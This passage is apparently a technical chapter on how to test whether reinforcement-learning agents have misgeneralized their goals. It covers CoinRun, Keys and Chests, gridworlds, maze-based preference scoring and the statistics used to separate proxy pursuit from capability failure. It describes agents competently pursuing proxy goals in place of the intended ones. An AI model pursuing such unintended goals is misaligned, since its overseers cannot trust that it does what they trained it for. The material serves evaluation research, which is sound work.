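### Changing a ratio

A proxy can also be a useful step towards the intended goal. In Langosco and colleagues' Keys and Chests game, the agent needs a key to open each chest, and only opening chests earns reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so a key was nearly always worth fetching. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to pick up all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it tried to collect the keys in its inventory, which the game displays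 in the top right corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode there.

Reversing the ratio of keys to chests didn't change the rules or the objects, but it filled the inventory. In training, an agent with a key soon used it on a chest, so it would rarely have seen a long row of keys in the inventory display in the corner. The agent occasionally chased those displayed keys, which looks like a mistake of perception and therefore at least partly a capability failure. An evaluator could count those episodes separately or hide the inventory display in a further test.

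A reader of jbkjr and Langosco's account suggested another interpretation of the main result: the agent may have learned to collect all the keys and then open all the chests. That would be an inefficient way to pursue the intended goal, not a different goal. After collecting the last key, an agent following this plan would go on to open every remaining chest, while one that valued only keys would not seek them out. Comparing the agent's routes with those of two scripted players, one that maximises keys and one that maximises opened chests, would also help distinguish the two interpretations.

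The return is a poor guide here because detours barely reduce it. With the training discount factor of 0.999, a 20-step detour takes only 2 percent off the value of the next chest. An agent can collect every useless key in the maze and still score close to the best possible return, as long as it gets to the chests before time runs out. Counting keys is more informative. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found it hard to define a proxy return for this game, so they recorded the average number of keys the agent was carrying to check that low test returns came from pursuing keys and not from a loss of skill. Their version has 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test. At most three chests can be opened in both cases, so the ratio of keys to chests changes without changing the number of available rewards, and an agent carrying more than three keys is probably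 collecting too many.

### Letting the episode run longer

*Goal Misgeneralization* includes two experiments in which the researchers didn't move or replace anything. In one, Monster Gridworld, the agent earns reward for apples and picks up shields against monsters. The researchers only lengthened the episode from 25 steps to 200.

The grid is 14 by 14 and starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. When a monster runs into an agent with a shield, the monster and the shield both disappear. Some monsters are nearly always left during the first 25 steps, so "prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters" lead to almost the same behaviour. Later, a competent agent has often destroyed every monster, which makes shields worthless, but the agents trained on short episodes kept collecting them. The researchers trained ten agents for each episode length, dropped the best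 and the worst, and ran the other eight for 100 episodes each, so the result does not depend on a single network.

Training rewarded apples but never shields. The agent had enough information to tell the two goals apart, but it could do well without using that information.

This design is useful because the agent's own success produces the new situation, as might happen to a system in use, but it gives the experimenter less control over what changes. By step 100, the monsters may be gone, but the agent may also hold more shields than it ever did in training, where it had only 25 steps to gather them. If its network has a memory, as the paper's CoinRun agent did, that memory has been running for far longer than in any training episode. An agent whose behaviour drifts for that reason has a capability problem. A simple extra test would be to start a 25-step episode with no monsters. If the agent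 still prefers shields, the length of the episode is not the cause.

### A change the agent causes while it learns

Tree Gridworld does away with the line between training and testing. The agent earns 1 for each tree it chops on a 10-by-10 grid that starts with ten trees. There are no episodes and no resets, and the agent learns all the time. When there are fewer than ten trees, the chance that a new one appears is

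r = max(r_min, r_max · log(1 + n) / log(1 + n_max))

where n is the number of trees left, n_max = 10, r_max = 0.3 and r_min = 0.000001. With nine trees standing the chance is about 0.29, and with one tree it is about 0.09. With none it is one in a million. The best policy is therefore to hold back when trees are scarce.

At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so there were usually ten trees. Getting better at chopping always increased its reward, so "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" were both consistent with this early experience. Then the agent became good enough to clear most of its grids, and a long stretch with almost no reward followed. Eventually it learned to leave the trees alone when there were six or fewer and to chop freely when there were seven or more.

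To show that the policy had changed and not just the supply of trees, the researchers froze the agent at various points in training and measured its "affinity" for trees. They ran each frozen policy for 200 steps with a fixed number of trees, replacing any tree as soon as the agent chopped it, and calculated

affinity = (agent's return − random policy's return) / (greedy policy's return − random policy's return)

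A value of 0 means that the agent chops no more than a random policy does, and 1 means that it chops like a policy that always goes for trees. Just before the collapse, affinity was well above zero even with one to three trees left. The measure usefully holds the environment fixed while the agent varies. But it places the trees at random, and in a real run the last trees tend to be far from the agent because it chops the near ones first.

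Of all these examples, this one is the hardest to accept as goal misgeneralization. The agent had never been on a bare grid and had no way of knowing how slowly trees grow back. An agent that wanted as much wood as possible over its whole life, but didn't know this, would also have cut down every tree, as would one that steeply discounted later rewards. The paper's argument is that the agent could chop at any given speed, so it was physically able to chop sustainably. It was, but knowing when to slow down is arguably part of the skill. The agent's recovery doesn't show whether its knowledge or its goal was at fault, because further learning could have corrected either.

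### Replacing a partner

The researchers designed most of these environments to make agents misgeneralize, and *Goal Misgeneralization* concedes that such examples reveal little about how often the problem arises in practice. By contrast, the agent that followed an "anti-expert" came from another DeepMind project, where researchers trained it to learn from a companion and did not set out to give it a proxy goal.

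The sphere-visiting task takes place in a simulated world 32 metres square, with obstacles and five spheres. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), the report on the original project, explains that the expert bot dropped out at random during training because an agent that always has an expert comes to depend on it and can't manage alone. The designers had therefore noticed the problem with a partner that was always present and fixed it, but the partner was still always right when it was there. "Follow the partner" and "visit the spheres in the right order" led to different behaviour only when the new bot went to the wrong sphere every time.

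The replacement bots also never dropped out, which was a second change in the test. That alone can't explain the bad result, because the agent did about as well as the expert when the two were paired. But following a bad partner also produced a long run of penalties, which training would seldom have contained. Although the agent could observe these penalties, it may have had no practice in responding to them while a partner was in view. If so, it lacked the skill to stop following a bad partner.

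Running the agent without a partner would help narrow down the explanation. If it can find the order by trial and error, it knows how to use penalties, and its failure to do so next to an anti-expert is stronger evidence that its goal is to follow. This explanation is more likely because, according to the 2022 report, the full agent recognises when it needs to act on its own. The researchers also included a random partner, which is a useful intermediate case.

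### Checking a level with a shortest-path search

Moving the cheese out of the corner doesn't guarantee that a level will separate the intended goal from the proxy, but a program can check each level before any agent plays it. In the maze below, # is a wall, M is the mouse, C is the cheese and K is the corner that an agent with the proxy goal would seek. The mouse can move up, down, left or right.

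```
#######
#K....#
#.##.##
#.#C..#
#.#.#.#
#..M..#
#######
```

A breadth-first search gives the mouse's square the number 0, every open square next to it 1, every unnumbered square next to those 2, and so on until it has nowhere left to go. Each number is then the length of the shortest route from the mouse:

```
#######
#67656#
#5##4##
#4#234#
#3#1#3#
#21012#
#######
```

The cheese is 2 steps from the mouse's start, so the level is solvable. If there were walls directly below the cheese and to its right, the search would never reach it, and the evaluator should discard the level. The corner is 6 steps from the mouse's start, and a second search, starting from the cheese, shows that it is also 6 steps from the cheese. Going to the corner by way of the cheese would take 2 + 6 = 8 steps, so a mouse that takes a shortest route to the corner will not pass the cheese.

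If the two sums are equal, at least one shortest route goes through the cheese. To check whether all of them do, the program treats the cheese's square as a wall and searches again. Two small changes to the maze show why this matters. One moves the cheese to the left-hand passage, two squares below the corner. The other keeps the cheese in place and starts the mouse one square higher.

| Layout | Mouse to cheese | Cheese to corner | Mouse to corner | Mouse to corner, cheese square blocked | Shortest routes to the corner |
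|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As drawn | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | All miss the cheese |
| Cheese in left-hand passage | 4 | 2 | 6 | 8 | All pass the cheese |
| Mouse one square higher | 1 | 6 | 7 | 7 | One passes it, one doesn't |

If play continues after the mouse eats the cheese, the second layout is non-distinguishing. The third is distinguishing, but if corner-seekers chose between the two routes at random, about half might pass. Only the layout as drawn catches every corner-seeker that takes a shortest route.

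If the episode ends at the cheese, the second layout formally counts as distinguishing, because a mouse that perfectly pursued the corner would take the 8-step route round the other side to avoid the cheese. But a trained network that has learned to head for the corner will probably take the short route and run into the cheese. It is therefore safer to keep only test levels in which every shortest route to the corner misses the cheese, whether or not reaching the cheese ends the episode.

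What the mouse does after reaching the corner also affects its return. With a discount factor of 0.999 and a reward of 1, the best return in the drawn maze is 0.999. A mouse that stays in the corner gets 0, but one that wanders on to the cheese arrives after 12 steps and gets 0.989. Its regret is only 0.01, so judged by returns alone, it would look like a mouse that had headed for the cheese from the start. A test can avoid this by ending the episode when the mouse reaches either place, much as Ramanauskas and Şimşek did with their two objects, or at least by recording which place it reached first.

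When a level has several objects to collect, the search also has to consider their order. For the Keys and Chests levels, Abdel Sadek and colleagues compute the shortest distance between every pair of objects, then try every order of collecting three keys and opening three chests in which each chest comes after a key to open it. With 3 keys and 10 chests, there are 6 orders for the keys, 720 ways to choose and order the chests, and 5 ways to interleave the two, which makes 21,600 sequences. A computer can evaluate these quickly, and the best one gives the highest possible return. That return isn't enough to classify the level, because the classification also depends on how much a key is worth under the proxy goal. The researchers therefore use an approximate rule that levels with many keys and few chests are distinguishing. The rule fails when all the keys are on the best route to the chests,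 because collecting them all then adds no distance.

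## Controls and scoring that show whether the skill survived

A mouse that gets a low return on distinguishing levels may have headed for the corner, but it may also have got lost or never have learned to navigate mazes, or walls may have cut off the cheese. Other measurements can help rule these explanations out:

| Measurement | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| True return on held-out, non-distinguishing levels | The agent never learned the task, or only memorised its training levels |
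| Proxy return on distinguishing levels | The agent lost its skills when the levels changed |
| Both returns for a random agent | The result is what luck alone would produce |
| True return of an agent trained directly on the test distribution | The altered levels are too hard for this kind of network |
| Best achievable return in each level | The levels have no solution |

Human players can serve as a further reference, and in longer games it helps to score subtasks separately.

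### From a low return to a diagnosis

Abdel Sadek and colleagues relied on the top two rows of the table to attribute low returns to goal misgeneralization. They tested each trained agent on 256 non-distinguishing levels and 256 distinguishing ones. Two of their three games were the corner game and a variant in which the cheese normally sits on a dish. In both, agents from every training method they compared earned a high return on the non-distinguishing levels, so they could all navigate. For the distinguishing levels, the researchers added a proxy reward function, used only for scoring, that pays 1 for reaching the corner or the dish. On these levels, the proxy return was high where the true return was low.

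In a maze, this is strong evidence that the agent's skills survived. The evidence would be weaker if pursuing the proxy took little skill, such as running right along an empty row.

The proxy return also has a ceiling, which may be well below 1. The generator for the corner game's distinguishing levels turns each square into a wall with 25 percent probability, apparently including the corner. Walls can also block the way to an open corner, which happens in about 18 percent of levels when the cheese is there. A flawless corner-seeker would therefore reach the corner in about 0.75 × 0.82, or roughly 60 percent, of the distinguishing levels. An evaluator who expected a proxy return close to 1 would wrongly conclude that this agent navigates poorly.

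The third game, Keys and Chests, has no single proxy reward to score. A proxy might give a reward of 1 − η for each key and η for each chest, with η between 0 and 1. An η close to 1 nearly matches the intended goal, while an η close to 0 rewards almost only keys. Nothing in the training setup favours one value, so the researchers counted keys instead.

That count would be more convincing if it were compared with a random agent's. A mouse moving at random through a maze with 10 keys and 3 chests will come across keys more often than chests, so it might also collect more keys than it can use.

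The return on non-distinguishing levels matters just as much. In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers trained some agents against an adversary that picked the levels where the agent earned least. In the corner game, the adversary kept returns low by storing levels that had no solution, which made up about 80 percent of its stored levels for most training mixtures. The agents got a low return on the distinguishing levels, much like agents that head for the corner, but they also did badly with the cheese in its usual place. The paper describes these methods as failing "to mitigate goal misgeneralization", but an agent that can't find the cheese even in its usual place has a capability failure.

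### How high a good score can be

The share of unsolvable levels can differ between the two halves of a test. In the corner game, about 18 percent of the non-distinguishing levels are unsolvable, compared with about 7 percent of the distinguishing ones, because walls block a corner more easily than a square in the middle. A perfect agent would therefore succeed in 82 percent of the non-distinguishing levels and 93 percent of the distinguishing ones. An agent that succeeds in 80 percent of each group has solved 98 percent of the solvable non-distinguishing levels but only 86 percent of the solvable distinguishing ones.

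A search program can make this correction level by level. If the shortest path to the cheese has d steps, the best return is γ^(d−1), and if there is no path, it is 0. But a level that a search program can solve may still be too hard for a network that has to learn from observations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore also trained agents only on distinguishing levels and treated those agents' return as the most to expect. These agents are a reference only for the kind of level they trained on. In Keys and Chests, they did worse on the ordinary levels, where keys are scarce, because they had never trained on them.

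An agent trained on the test distribution doesn't always achieve the best possible return. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent that had only seen the coin at the right-hand end of the level ask for help from an "expert" trained with the coin in random places. They also trained a controller on the test levels to choose which of the two agents acted at each step, and it outscored the expert playing alone.

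Their experiment also benefited from a random control. The researchers tried several rules for when the agent should ask for help, based on how unsure it was of its next move or how unusual the screen looked. Over 1,000 levels, every rule beat the unaided agent. But an agent that asked at random moments clearly beat the rules based on uncertainty and did about as well as those based on unusual screens. Most of the benefit seems to have come from having an expert play part of the level rather than from knowing when to ask.

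None of these references shows that the agent under test could have reached the coin if it had tried. To test this, an evaluator could leave the coin at the end of the level but make the end as hard to reach as the moved coins, for example by putting it on a high platform. An agent that climbs that platform but ignores a coin on a similar one halfway through the level has the jumping skill to reach both, though it may not recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place.

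### Coins collected by accident

An agent that runs to the right in CoinRun will sometimes touch the coin by accident. To measure how often, Langosco and colleagues used an "invisible coin", whose position the game tracks but doesn't draw, so the agent can't be aiming for it. The base rate is the share of levels in which the agent touches that spot.

The base rate makes it possible to estimate how often the agent gets the coin on purpose. Suppose it deliberately gets the coin in a fraction s of the levels, and in the rest it behaves as if the coin were invisible and hits it with probability b. Its overall success rate p is then

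p = s + (1 − s) b, which gives s = (p − b) / (1 − b)

Teachers use the same formula to correct multiple-choice tests for guessing. It assumes that accidents are as likely in levels where the agent is seeking the coin as in levels where it isn't, so s is only an estimate.

In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the original experiment with 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of them. For comparison, they wrote a script that cycles randomly between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right, without looking at the screen. It got the coin 55.50 percent of the time. The corrected rate is

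(0.5913 − 0.555) / (1 − 0.555) ≈ 0.08

The agent succeeded in 59 percent of levels but seems to have gone after the coin in only about one in twelve.

Even 8 percent is probably too high, because the base rate comes from a script that runs into monsters and lava the trained agent has learned to avoid. An agent that survives longer covers more ground and hits more coins by accident, so the trained agent's own base rate was probably above 55.5 percent. Armstrong and colleagues consider it plausible that longer survival accounts for the whole difference, and they saw the agent run past coins and jump against the wall at the end. Sampling error is too small to explain the difference, at only about 0.4 percentage points on 59.13 percent with 50,000 levels. An invisible-coin test on the trained agent would have given the right base rate.

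### What the ACE agent achieved

That paper's main purpose was to present an agent that generalizes correctly. The agent uses ACE, a proprietary algorithm from Aligned AI, a company Armstrong co-founded. It first explored 50 altered levels without receiving any reward and saved the images from its first 50 steps in each. ACE compared these with rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two hypotheses about what earned reward: reaching the right-hand end, or getting the coin.

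A "prudent" version of the agent then pursued the average of the two hypotheses. It received no new reward information and got the coin in 65.42 percent of levels. In the other version, a person was shown two images, one typical of each hypothesis, and picked the right one. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on altered levels, with the chosen hypothesis as its reward, and got the coin 71.70 percent of the time. Correcting for the script's base rate lowers these figures to 22 and 36 percent, which are probably still somewhat too high for the same reason as before.

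The prudent agent's result better measures what ACE can do alone, because the person chose the correct reward for the other version. Both versions learned from altered levels before the test, so neither result is zero-shot. Fortune (2023) reported that Armstrong saw good progress with half as many examples, and that the company was still aiming for zero-shot learning.

The paper presents the CoinRun challenge as solved, but it doesn't compare ACE with an agent trained with the real reward on randomly placed coins. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether 71.70 percent is close to the most this kind of agent can achieve or far below it.

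### Equal scores, opposite diagnoses

In an invented example, two agents each play the same 400 altered levels, and each gets the coin 100 times. When they miss it, agent A usually reaches the end of the level and agent B usually dies. The evaluator then runs each agent in another 400 levels where the coin is invisible. A touches the coin's location 88 times and B 32 times, so their base rates are 22 and 8 percent.

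| Outcome | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the coin | 100, or 25% (21 to 29%) | 100, or 25% (21 to 29%) |
| Misses the coin, reaches the end | 240, or 60% (55 to 65%) | 30, or 7.5% (5 to 11%) |
| Dies without the coin | 60, or 15% (12 to 19%) | 270, or 67.5% (63 to 72%) |
| Base rate | 22% | 8% |
| Corrected coin rate | 4% (−4 to 11%) | 18% (13 to 24%) |

The three outcomes have Wilson intervals, which work well for proportions even when counts are small. The intervals for the corrected rate also account for uncertainty in the base rate.

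Agent A's skills survived, since it reached the end in 80 percent of the levels where it missed the coin. The interval for its corrected rate includes zero, so there is no clear sign that it seeks the coin at all. This combination is goal misgeneralization. The evaluator would need about 1,500 levels of each kind, instead of 400, to distinguish a true rate of 4 percent from zero.

Agent B seems to go after the coin in some levels, but it dies in two-thirds of them, so its main problem is a capability failure. The run with non-distinguishing levels can show whether it lost its skills in the altered levels or never had them. A death rate of 10 percent in that run would mean that moving the coin disrupted B's play, while 65 percent would mean that B was a poor player from the start.

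Swapping the base rates would make each agent look like the other. With B's base rate of 8 percent, A would appear to seek the coin in 18 percent of levels, and with A's base rate of 22 percent, B would appear to seek it in only 4 percent. B has the lower base rate because it dies early and covers less ground. An evaluator therefore has to measure the base rate on the agent under test, and measure it again after any further training.

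The example also depends on recording deaths separately from runs that reach the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues measured how often agents died or got stuck on the training levels, but on the altered levels they measured how often agents missed the coin and reached the end. The training figure can't show whether the altered levels made the agents die more often.

In some episodes, the agent neither dies nor reaches the end of the level. In one level that Armstrong and colleagues illustrate, the standard agent stops in front of some monsters and reaches neither the coin nor the end. CoinRun ends an episode after 1,000 steps, so running out of time should be scored as a separate outcome. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* does this in its mazes by recording how often the agent reaches neither of two objects.

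An evaluator can test a scoring method on players whose faults are already known. The method should classify a script that always runs to the right as pursuing the proxy, and an agent with a corrupted view of the screen, like the one in Langosco and colleagues' slides, as a capability failure. If it can't distinguish these two, its classification of a trained network is weak evidence.

### Labels, clips and single training runs

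Without a proxy return, a failure is easy to mislabel. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) treats the gridworld test that moved both the goal and the lava as goal misgeneralization, although the agent got stuck. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) repeats the example with the same label.

An agent pursuing the corner where the goal used to be should reach it at least some of the time, but the 2024 paper's evidence is a drawing of one route that doesn't reach the goal. According to the paper, the agent had learned to follow the wall and not to step into lava, but hadn't learned how to get around the lava. That looks more like a missing skill than a competently pursued goal. Counting how often the agent reached the old corner, with the lava left in place, would test this.

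Short clips are even weaker evidence, because somebody chose them. The CoinRun clips on the website for *Goal Misgeneralization* are labeled "cherry-picked videos". Clips can show what a failure looks like and suggest a proxy to score. They can't show how common the failure is, since even agent B has 30 episodes in which it misses the coin and runs neatly to the end. Evaluators who publish clips can give a fairer picture by drawing them at random from each outcome.

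Confidence intervals like those in the table account for variation in which levels were sampled, but not for variation between training runs. Two networks trained the same way from different random seeds can end up pursuing different goals, so testing one network on a million levels doesn't show what another will pursue. Five agents that each play 400 levels therefore provide five observations of the training method, not 2,000.

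The Wilson interval is also useful for estimating the share of training runs that would misgeneralize. If all n trained agents do, the 95 percent interval starts at n / (n + 3.84), so with one agent it runs from 21 to 100 percent. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) applies the method to 50 training seeds in a different problem. When all 50 succeed at a task, the interval for a new seed's chance of success is 92.9 to 100 percent, and when none does, it is 0 to 7.1 percent.

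Average returns need more care than yes-or-no outcomes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) found that published median scores from 5 to 20 training runs could be far too high or too low, and recommended reporting interval estimates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives that advice. For safety-critical tasks, it also recommends reporting the average of the worst cases, because an overall mean can hide them.

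Researchers usually compute a confidence interval for an average with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the results and measures how much the average varies. But *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking, found that bootstrap intervals from a few seeds often miss the true value. It concluded that researchers need at least 100 seeds for each algorithm-environment pair.

Training a hundred seeds takes much less time in a small game. Langosco and colleagues needed about 30 hours on one graphics processor to train each CoinRun agent, so 100 agents would take about 3,000 hours. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained an agent for the corner game in about 40 minutes on a newer processor, so 100 agents would take about 67 hours.

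## Measuring preferences across many pairs of objects

A proxy return is useful only if the evaluator has guessed the right proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could score "reach the corner" because they had put the cheese there themselves. An object with several features allows many more possible proxies. In the yellow-gem test of Langosco and colleagues, a mouse that picks the gem over a red line may prefer yellow, prefer gems or avoid red, and the evaluator can't tell which from one comparison. An evaluator can learn more by offering the agent many pairs of objects and inferring from all its choices how much it values each feature.

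Brown and Young measured preferences across 276 pairs of objects in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. The pairs came from 24 objects, one for each combination of four colours and six shapes. The colour green and two of the shapes, circles and hollow diamonds, appeared only in the test, so only 12 of the objects served as training goals. A program generated each maze on an 8-by-8 grid, made each square a wall with 20 percent probability, and discarded any maze with an open square the agent couldn't reach. Each square filled 16 by 16 pixels of the agent's view, so objects didn't vanish as the line did in the original test.

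Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach a single object, such as a red cross, and gave some of them a second stage of training with a new goal. They trained 298 agents in all, including those whose training mazes also contained a distractor, a second object that was not the goal. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of objects, for 100 episodes per pair, without further training.

Each episode was recorded as one of three outcomes, depending on whether the agent reached one object, the other, or neither. Without the third outcome, an agent that got stuck in 90 of 100 episodes and split the other ten evenly would look the same as one that navigated perfectly and had no preference. A high "neither" rate can mean that the agent got lost or that it wanted neither object. The 23 of 276 pairs that include the object the agent last trained on help distinguish these explanations. If the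 agent reliably reaches that object but leaves others alone, it can still navigate a maze.

### From choices to scores

Brown and Young summarise an agent's choices with Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. Each object gets a score V, and the chance of choosing A over B is the logistic function of the difference:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

One unit on this scale equals about 174 Elo points, the unit used in chess ratings. "Neither" counts as another option with its score fixed at 0, so a negative score means the agent is more likely to end up with nothing than with that object.

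Suppose an agent's scores are 1.0 for a red cross, 0.2 for a blue cross and −0.5 for a red ring:

| Pair | Difference | First over second | Reaches first | Reaches second | Reaches neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross, blue cross | 0.8 | 69% | 55% | 25% | 20% |
| Blue cross, red ring | 0.7 | 67% | 43% | 21% | 35% |
| Red cross, red ring | 1.5 | 82% | 63% | 14% | 23% |

The "first over second" column leaves out episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Its first two entries determine the third, because odds of 2.23 to 1 and 2.01 to 1 multiply to 4.48 to 1, or 82 percent. If the agent instead chose the red cross over the ring only 55 percent of the time, no three scores would fit its choices. If it preferred the ring to the red cross, its choices would form a cycle and it would have no ranking.

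The Elo system produces ratings even for cyclic results, so fitted scores alone are little evidence of a consistent ranking. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that when results don't fit additive scores, the long-run ratings depend on how often each pair meets. The scores should therefore be tested on pairs left out of the fitting. Brown and Young fitted each agent's scores to three-quarters of its pairs and predicted the rest. Excluding near-ties, where the rates for the two objects were within 10 percentage points, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent preferred 89.73 percent of the time. The predicted probabilities were off by about 9 percentage points on average.

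Guessing would predict half of these choices correctly, so most of an agent's choices fit one ranking, and it makes sense to say that the agent prefers some objects to others. The result supports the logistic formula less strongly, because predicting the winner only requires the right order. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) points out that choices can have no cycles and still not fit additive scores.

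A stricter test uses triples of objects. If each object has one score and the noise is random and independent, then whenever A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. In the example, the agent would have to choose the red cross over the ring at least 69 percent of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) applied this test to seven language models and rejected a single ranking in nearly every case. One model, asked whom a runaway car should hit, chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured the old woman over the athlete. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better. Brown and Young's 24 objects form 2,024 triples, so the test would suit their agents too. An agent that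 followed colour in some mazes and shape in others might fail it even with a directional accuracy near 90 percent.

### What a consistent ranking leaves open

A consistent ranking can have causes other than the agent's goals. Black objects got the lowest average scores in Brown and Young's mazes, where the walls are also black. An agent that has trouble seeing an object will pass it over in pair after pair, just as it would if it saw the object and didn't want it.

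Language models show another gap, between the outcomes they choose and how well they work toward them. *Utility Engineering* (2025) fitted scores to models' choices between pairs of outcomes and found that the choices became more coherent as the models grew. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated this with seven models, and the scores predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices. They then told each model that if its essay, translation or other text won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Judges preferred the texts written for highly ranked outcomes only 51.2 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. Simply urging the models to do well gave a win rate of 76.8 percent, so they were able to write better.

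The gap should be smaller for a maze agent, which expresses its choice by walking to the object. But objects appear at random distances in these mazes, and averaging over those distances doesn't show how much farther the agent would walk to reach the object it prefers. An evaluator could measure this by repeating some pairs with the preferred object farther and farther away.

### How the order of training shapes preferences

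To compare features instead of objects, Brown and Young averaged the scores of all objects that share a feature. Shape usually outweighed colour, and crosses attracted agents most strongly. An agent trained on a red cross preferred other crosses to other red things, but an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only slightly preferred diamonds.

Agents kept preferences from early training. One that learned to reach blue diamonds and then red crosses still preferred blue objects and diamonds after the second stage. Across all the two-stage agents without distractors, a feature that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than it did in matched agents whose first goal had a different feature instead.

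When two successive goals shared a feature, the shared feature blocked learning about the new one. An agent that had already learned to reach one red object and then trained on red crosses came to value red even more, but it valued crosses far less than an agent trained on red crosses from the start. This is probably because going for red things already earned much of the reward. Some training curves support this explanation, since reward usually dropped when the goal changed, but not when the agent's earlier training already led it towards the new object. Brown and Young compare their account to theories of animal conditioning, which predict the same effect. An animal that has learned that a light signals food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

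Order therefore matters when goals share a feature. With no shared feature, Brown and Young saw no strong effect of reversing the two stages.

### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's preferences from a description of its training, without looking at the agent. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden numbers and simulates how training would change them:

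1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten zeros and ones, one for each colour and shape. A red cross has a 1 for red and a 1 for cross.
2. Calculate the object's value as v = φ · S**w**, where **w** holds the ten hidden numbers. The matrix S sets how quickly the agent comes to value each feature and how far training on one feature affects the value of another.
3. Turn values into choices. Each object's probability is proportional to e^v, and "neither" counts as an object of value 0.
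4. Simulate a training stage by moving **w** uphill, in 100 small steps, on J = π + τ h(π). Here π is the probability of reaching the goal, and h(π) is its entropy, which is highest when π is one half and so keeps the simulated agent from becoming completely reliable. For a second stage, start from the **w** that the first stage produced.
5. Compare the predicted choices with the real ones, and adjust S, τ and the starting value of **w** to improve the match. All 298 agents share these 57 settings.

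Without a distractor, the slope of J is zero when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, so training stops at a value of 1.43, or an 81 percent chance of reaching the goal. A full stage then changes the hidden numbers by

**w**_new = **w**_old + [(1/τ − v_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

where v_old is the goal's value before the stage begins. The change is proportional to the shortfall 1/τ − v_old, so an agent that already values the new goal learns little from it. The change also goes only in the direction set by that goal's features, which leaves much of what the agent valued before in place.

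Putting the published settings into this formula gives the following feature values. An object's value is the sum of its colour and its shape.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | −0.19 | 1.63 | −0.75 |
| Red diamond | 0.67 | −0.71 | 0.76 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.15 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.13 | 1.30 | 0.30 |

A simulated agent trained only on red crosses values the cross shape at 1.63, but one trained on red diamonds and then red crosses values it at 0.28. Training on red diamonds raises the value of a red cross from −1.38, its value before any training, to −0.04. Training on red crosses then has to raise it only about half as far, and part of that increase goes to the color red. An agent trained in the opposite order still values the cross shape at 1.30.

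The simulated agent would choose a red plus over a blue diamond 67 percent of the time, even though the red diamond row looks evenly balanced between colour and shape. This is because training on diamonds also makes a plus more attractive, but not blue. The result agrees with the real agent's preference for red things.

### Where the predictions succeed and fail

Brown and Young measured the error of their predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match:

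| Prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Equal chances for all three outcomes | 0.368 |
| Only the last training stage counts | 0.204 |
| All stages count, but their order doesn't | 0.153 |
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 |
| Feature values fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.125 |
| Object scores fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.092 |

The last row shows the best result possible for any method that gives each object one score. Latent policy gradients closes nearly four-fifths of the gap between guessing and that result. When Brown and Young held out a quarter of the training histories, the error rose only to 0.153. A version fitted to one-stage agents also predicted two-stage agents fairly well, with an error of 0.185 compared with 0.378 for guessing.

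The method picked the more popular object in 87.7 percent of clear cases. Its accuracy fell to 79.0 percent when Brown and Young removed "neither" and considered only the choice between the two objects. Some of its success therefore comes from predicting how often an agent reaches either object, which is less useful to an evaluator who wants to know what the agent is pursuing.

More than half of the remaining error comes from the assumption that feature values add up. This assumption doesn't hold for an agent that wants red crosses but doesn't want other red things or other crosses. Knowing the order of training also improves the method surprisingly little, even though order has visible effects. Brown and Young conclude that these effects account for a small part of the variation and that their model may not capture them fully. Their experiments cover one algorithm, one network design and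 one kind of maze. The evaluator also has to know which features matter before starting the simulation.

### The same training with a different seed

Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed, so some of the apparent effect of training history may be due to chance. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had already run the complementary experiment, in which their 100 agents differed only in the seed, which set each network's initial weights and training levels.

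Each agent played the same 1,000 held-out levels. The researchers measured episode length to check that agents could still navigate. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, and a random one took about 96. Most agents trained on a yellow line kept their skills and strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Several others navigated just as well but had no preference. The researchers also offered a red line and a green line to another 100 agents that had learned the same task, in mazes with plain black backgrounds. Those with a preference split roughly evenly between the two lines.

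The researchers also used an invisible object to measure how often an agent steps on an object by accident. This happened about 20 percent of the time on the agent's way to the yellow line, so they treated 80 percent as a complete preference. At that accident rate, the pairwise scores of two objects would differ by only 1.4 even if the agent had an absolute preference. Random placement makes accidents equally likely for both objects, so accidents shrink the differences without reversing the order.

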